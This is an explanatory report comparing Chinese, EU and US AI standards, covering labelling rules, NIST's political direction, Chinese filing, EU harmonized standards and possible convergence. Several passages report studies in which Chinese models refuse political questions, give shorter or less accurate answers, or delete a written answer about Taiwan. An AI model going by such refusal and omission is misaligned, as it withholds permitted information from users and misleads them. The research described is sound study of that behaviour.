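The Chinese and European rules are closest on labelling. GB 45438, China's mandatory labelling standard, requires services to add a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the service. The CAC measures that the standard supports also require platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels and warn users when content is or may be AI-generated. GB/T 45654 simply requires providers to follow these rules.

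Article 50 of the AI Act splits the duties differently, between AI providers and the organisations that use AI. Providers of generative AI systems must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, and providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

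Both sets of rules make fake images and recordings easier to recognise. China's rules rely more on visible labels and give platforms a larger role in checking. They also make content easier to trace to its source, which helps fight fraud but could help the authorities find whoever made a political satire.

### Are only China's standards political?

The American government has made political demands of its own standards agency, NIST. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) orders NIST to cut topics such as climate change from the AI RMF. It also tells federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". An executive order issued with the plan makes this a requirement for all federal agencies, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

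NIST hasn't finished revising the AI RMF, but it has already changed its terminology. In September 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) then used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence for NIST's AI testing centre. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against machine learning, labelled a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report.

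China's standards are not the only political ones, but the more important difference is how each government uses its preferences. A Chinese company has to satisfy the regulator before it can open a chatbot to the public, while an American developer that fails the purchasing test loses federal customers but can still offer the same model to everyone else. The American test could still affect other users, because a developer that sells one model to everybody might change it for all of them to win federal contracts, though the public could then turn to a competitor that hadn't.

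The Action Plan also directed NIST's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to examine Chinese models for censorship and party talking points. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 5 percent of English answers and 12 percent of Chinese ones for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

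CAISI's choice of question was political, and the commerce secretary presented the result as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the narrative test covered only one government's talking points. In a broader study, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how favourable each description was. Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Western models gave different results, and American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

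### The case for the Chinese rules, and their effect on answers

The official justification, given in the introduction to GB/T 45654, is that generative AI has brought many new cybersecurity risks and that services urgently need a common safety baseline. The political limits already applied to online content, and the regulator would find it odd to exempt chatbots from them. In the 2024 document, TC260 took its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" from those existing rules, which list 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types.

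That explains why the rules cover AI, but it doesn't justify the rules themselves. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, from Human Rights in China, objects that the law requires Chinese platforms to build the party's ideological censorship into their models. Omissions can also be harder to notice in a chatbot's smooth, confident answer than on a blocked web page, where an error message shows that something is missing.

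There is good evidence that Chinese models answer political questions differently from other models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused substantially more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it.

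Refusal rates alone are weaker evidence, because a model may be cautious about everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested whether the gap between political and other refusals was larger in Chinese models than in American ones. It was larger, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study did find that Chinese models' refusals depended on the domestic political context. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), for example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused questions that were sensitive in China but answered matching questions about France.

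Studies disagree about whether Chinese models show less state bias when prompted in other languages. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, answers from a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The China Media Project, using 50 questions that SpeechMap.ai asked in Chinese, English and Finnish, also found a stronger state bias in Chinese. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, based on over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, found almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.

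Part of the disagreement may come from testing different things. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, so it tested the models without any filter that a public chatbot might add. When the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Taiwan in English, it wrote a detailed answer, then deleted it seconds later and suggested talking about something else. A company abroad that downloads the model can avoid a filter like that, but not any bias the developer trained into the model.

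None of this shows how much of the effect comes from TC260's tests, and Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish a causal link with regulation. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, three months before GB/T 45654 was issued, which makes it harder to attribute R1's behaviour to that standard in particular. But TC260's 2024 document already had the same pass marks, so R1's developers could have been preparing for nearly identical tests. High refusal rates are harder to explain, because the tests also penalise models for refusing ordinary questions about China. Companies may fear one forbidden answer more than many unnecessary refusals.

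## What legal force does each standard have, and does meeting one count towards another?

Most of these standards are formally voluntary, but the consequences of ignoring them differ. In China, a company that ignored GB/T 45654 would struggle to release a chatbot to the public. In the EU, a provider of a high-risk system that ignored the harmonized standards would have to prove that it meets the AI Act in some other way. In the United States, ignoring the AI RMF usually has no consequence unless a contract or state law refers to it.

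### From self-assessment to filing in China

Providers must follow GB 45438, the mandatory labelling standard. GB/T 45654 is only recommended, but it gains force from the CAC's filing procedure, which it supports, according to its introduction.

A company planning a public chatbot first tests it against the standard, either itself or through an outside evaluator. It submits the results to the CAC's office in its province, which reviews them before the national CAC makes the final decision. A service that passes receives a filing number and must display it. Companies that only build an app on another company's filed model can use a lighter local procedure called registration.

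By April 2026, 868 large-model services had completed filing, according to CAC figures cited in Hogue-Spears's *China’s AI rules decide launch dates. Europe’s will too*. Filing is therefore a routine part of launching a chatbot, though we can't tell from the total how many applications failed or how much companies had to change. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the interim measures took effect in 2023. Hogue-Spears attributes the speed to the moderation and documentation systems Baidu had already built for its search engine. A newcomer without them would presumably need longer.

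The authorities also act after launch. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, which ran until early July, they dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and services. They may not check every clause of GB/T 45654, though. In a note to its translation, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The doubt seems most justified for training data. An official can put a thousand questions to a chatbot in a day or two, but can't easily confirm that everyone whose personal information is in the training data gave consent.

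### From request to presumption of conformity in the EU

A European standard for the AI Act starts with a request from the Commission. JTC 21 then writes the draft, while Commission officials attend its meetings as observers. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry on the draft, in which national members and other interested parties can comment. The members then normally hold a formal vote.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip that vote for the delayed AI standards if the enquiry result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of each standard, so companies may have to work with a text with known faults.

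A published standard gains legal effect only if the Commission reviews it against the Act, is satisfied, and cites it in the Official Journal. Providers that follow it then benefit from a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities. An annex to the standard shows which clauses cover which legal requirements, and the presumption applies only to those requirements.

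Only EN 18286, on quality management, has completed the process. It went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert records. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first harmonized standard for the Act in July, but providers couldn't rely on a presumption of conformity until October. That presumption is narrow because EN 18286 supports Article 17, which is about the provider's internal procedures. Following the standard therefore doesn't establish that a particular system is accurate or secure.

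The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, went to enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as the standard's publication date. The other requested standards were also still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it keeps up to date. The Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Their developers can use the Code of Practice, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

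Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 JTC 21 publications and 35 more in development, but only EN 18286 has the legal benefit. The published documents include technical reports on subjects such as environmental sustainability.

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament gives the extended deadline as August 2025, while a timeline from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Most of the standards missed both dates.

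The delay contributed to a change in the law. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, legislators named late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. They moved the high-risk deadlines as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
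| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A company selling the hospital triage chatbot can follow EN 18286 today, but the duties the standard helps with don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For most of the listed uses, the provider will carry out the conformity assessment itself. If an authority later finds that the declaration of conformity, the database registration or the technical documentation is missing, it can order the provider to fix the problem and, if the provider doesn't, take the system off the market. By contrast, the Chinese regulator normally assesses a chatbot before the public can use it.

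### Laws, contracts and certificates

NIST can't penalise a company for ignoring the AI RMF, but legislators and customers can give the framework some legal weight. Colorado's 2024 AI Act recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for an affirmative defence, an argument that can defeat a legal claim even if the facts alleged are true. Colorado repealed and replaced that act in 2026, as Dhiman notes. Texas's 2025 AI act included a similar defence for companies that substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Such laws reward companies for following the guidance but don't require them to.

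Dhiman also reports that US agencies and purchasing departments increasingly expect suppliers to use the AI RMF. A supplier that promises in a contract to use it can be liable for breaking that promise. The contract would need to be quite specific, though, because the AI RMF has no pass mark and a supplier could argue that almost any serious effort was enough.

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary too, but a company can get a certificate to show its customers. Accredited bodies issue these certificates, typically for three years with annual audits. The certificate covers how the company manages AI. It doesn't permit the company to put a particular system on the market, so it can't replace Chinese filing or an EU conformity assessment.

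### China's two committees

China's counterpart to SC 42 is SAC/TC28/SC42, a subcommittee of the national information technology committee. TC260's international counterpart is SC 27, the ISO/IEC committee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy. The CAC guides TC260's AI work, while the main guiding document for SAC/TC28/SC42 comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025).

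China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as GB/T 45081, a recommended standard in SAC/TC28/SC42's field. A company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore find no new requirements in GB/T 45081, but the company would still have to pass TC260's tests before opening a chatbot to the public in China.

The division between the two committees isn't strict. CESI is the secretariat of both, and in December 2025 SAC/TC28/SC42 published three recommended standards on large models to support the same interim measures as GB/T 45654.

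A Chinese standard can also use an international text without adopting it identically. GB/T 46347, a 2025 standard from SAC/TC28/SC42 on assessing risk management capability, takes its description of the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894 but adds its own risk grades and a quantitative method. SESEC classes it as neither an adoption nor a modification. A company that follows ISO/IEC 23894 would recognise the steps in GB/T 46347 but would still have to do the grading.

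By December 2025, more than 100 Chinese experts had registered with SC 42. Chinese experts led its working groups on data and on computational approaches, had led the development of six published standards, and were leading work on five more.

The market regulator counted 78 international AI standards in November 2026, compared with these 11 projects. Most of the 78 probably come from outside SC 42, though the two counts are a year apart and the regulator may count differently. According to Xinhua, 49 of the 78 are for particular sectors, and the regulator coordinated 15 technical bodies to develop them.

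### Why Europe doesn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

European standards bodies can adopt ISO texts in full, and the Commission prefers international standards where they fit. But the Commission requested a separate quality management standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match what the AI Act requires. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, gave much the same explanation in Shanghai in July 2025. He said the ISO/IEC standard has a different risk model and regulatory focus, according to SESEC's *CEN-CENELEC JTC21 Involved in 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC)*.

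The objection is reasonable because Article 17 requires a system for obeying a particular law. A certified company will already have many of the necessary procedures, but it has to check them against EN 18286 before it can claim the presumption of conformity.

### What a crosswalk can do

NIST (2025) published a crosswalk with Singapore, a table that matches the actions in the Generative AI Profile to items in AI Verify, the Singapore government's testing framework. A company that has worked through one framework can use the table to find the related parts of the other.

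The crosswalk between NIST's actions and Singapore's items is often loose. Sixteen of NIST's actions correspond to the same Singaporean safety item, 4.9.1, so a company that had completed that item couldn't assume it had done everything in all 16. The crosswalk has no legal force, since it only helps companies align their work with two sets of recommendations.

It is unclear whether any official crosswalk covers TC260's documents. A crosswalk between GB/T 45654 and NIST's documents would be easy to fill in for privacy or discrimination, but NIST has no equivalent to the Chinese standard's questions on harming the national image. Even where the topics match well, the Chinese pass marks would not carry over.

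### Selling one chatbot in three markets

Suppose the company that makes the triage chatbot wants to sell it in the United States, the EU and China, and the Chinese version needs filing. Dhiman recommends keeping one set of controls and evidence for NIST, ISO/IEC and the EU. The same approach would work for some of the Chinese material.

| Evidence | What the company could reuse | What it would have to produce afresh |
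|---|---|---|
| Management | Staff roles, policies and incident plans | EU compliance strategy and plan for monitoring the product after sale |
| Risks | List of possible failures and the people affected | Ranking by harm to health, safety and fundamental rights for the EU, and by TC260's grades if the draft standard takes effect |
| Tests | Security tests and the method for checking medical advice | Accuracy tests in each language, and TC260's question banks and refusal tests |
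| Training data | Records of sources, licences and consent | TC260's sampling of each source, and EU checks for bias |
| Official documents | Technical description of the system | EU declaration of conformity and registration, and the Chinese filing application |

The American version would need little beyond the shared file unless a customer asked for more. Medical device rules could add work in all three markets.

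Training data could be the most expensive problem. A company can write a missing report in a few weeks, but a new report won't help if a large data source fails TC260's 5 percent limit after the company has trained its model. The company may then need to retrain the model or build the Chinese version on one that a local company has already filed.

### Are China and the EU converging?

The case for convergence starts with ISO/IEC, because China and the EU both take part in its work and reuse its texts where they can. In Ifri's *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU* (October 2024), John Seaman argues that the two sides need common standards to cooperate on AI safety and avoid diverging further. Seaman recommends using established forums such as ISO/IEC for this, and setting clearer rules on how far foreign companies may take part in domestic standards work.

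Contacts continued at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where Hallensleben and other participants discussed AI governance and testing methods with CESI and SAC/TC28/SC42, according to CEN-CENELEC. Hallensleben had earlier co-led an international group on AI ethics with Tangli Liu of CESI, as CEN-CENELEC noted after the 2025 conference. The 2026 talks were about possible cooperation, so they don't yet spare a company any tests. CEN-CENELEC also doesn't name TC260 or the CAC, the bodies that matter most for filing, among the participants.

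The case for divergence is stronger where standards support a law. JTC 21 has written its own text in place of ISO/IEC 42001, and China is preparing to do something similar with ISO/IEC TS 25568, a China-led international project that will give guidance on the risks of generative AI. Experts from Alibaba Cloud are contributing to it while drafting a Chinese national standard on the same subject. At the December 2025 meeting, one of them said that the national standard would borrow the international framework but change the technical specifications too much to count as an adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard before the international text was ready.

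The standards are therefore likely to converge most in vocabulary, management systems and perhaps testing methods, where neither side has to give up control over what it allows on its market. This would save companies some work, but they would still need approval in China and a separate conformity assessment in the EU.
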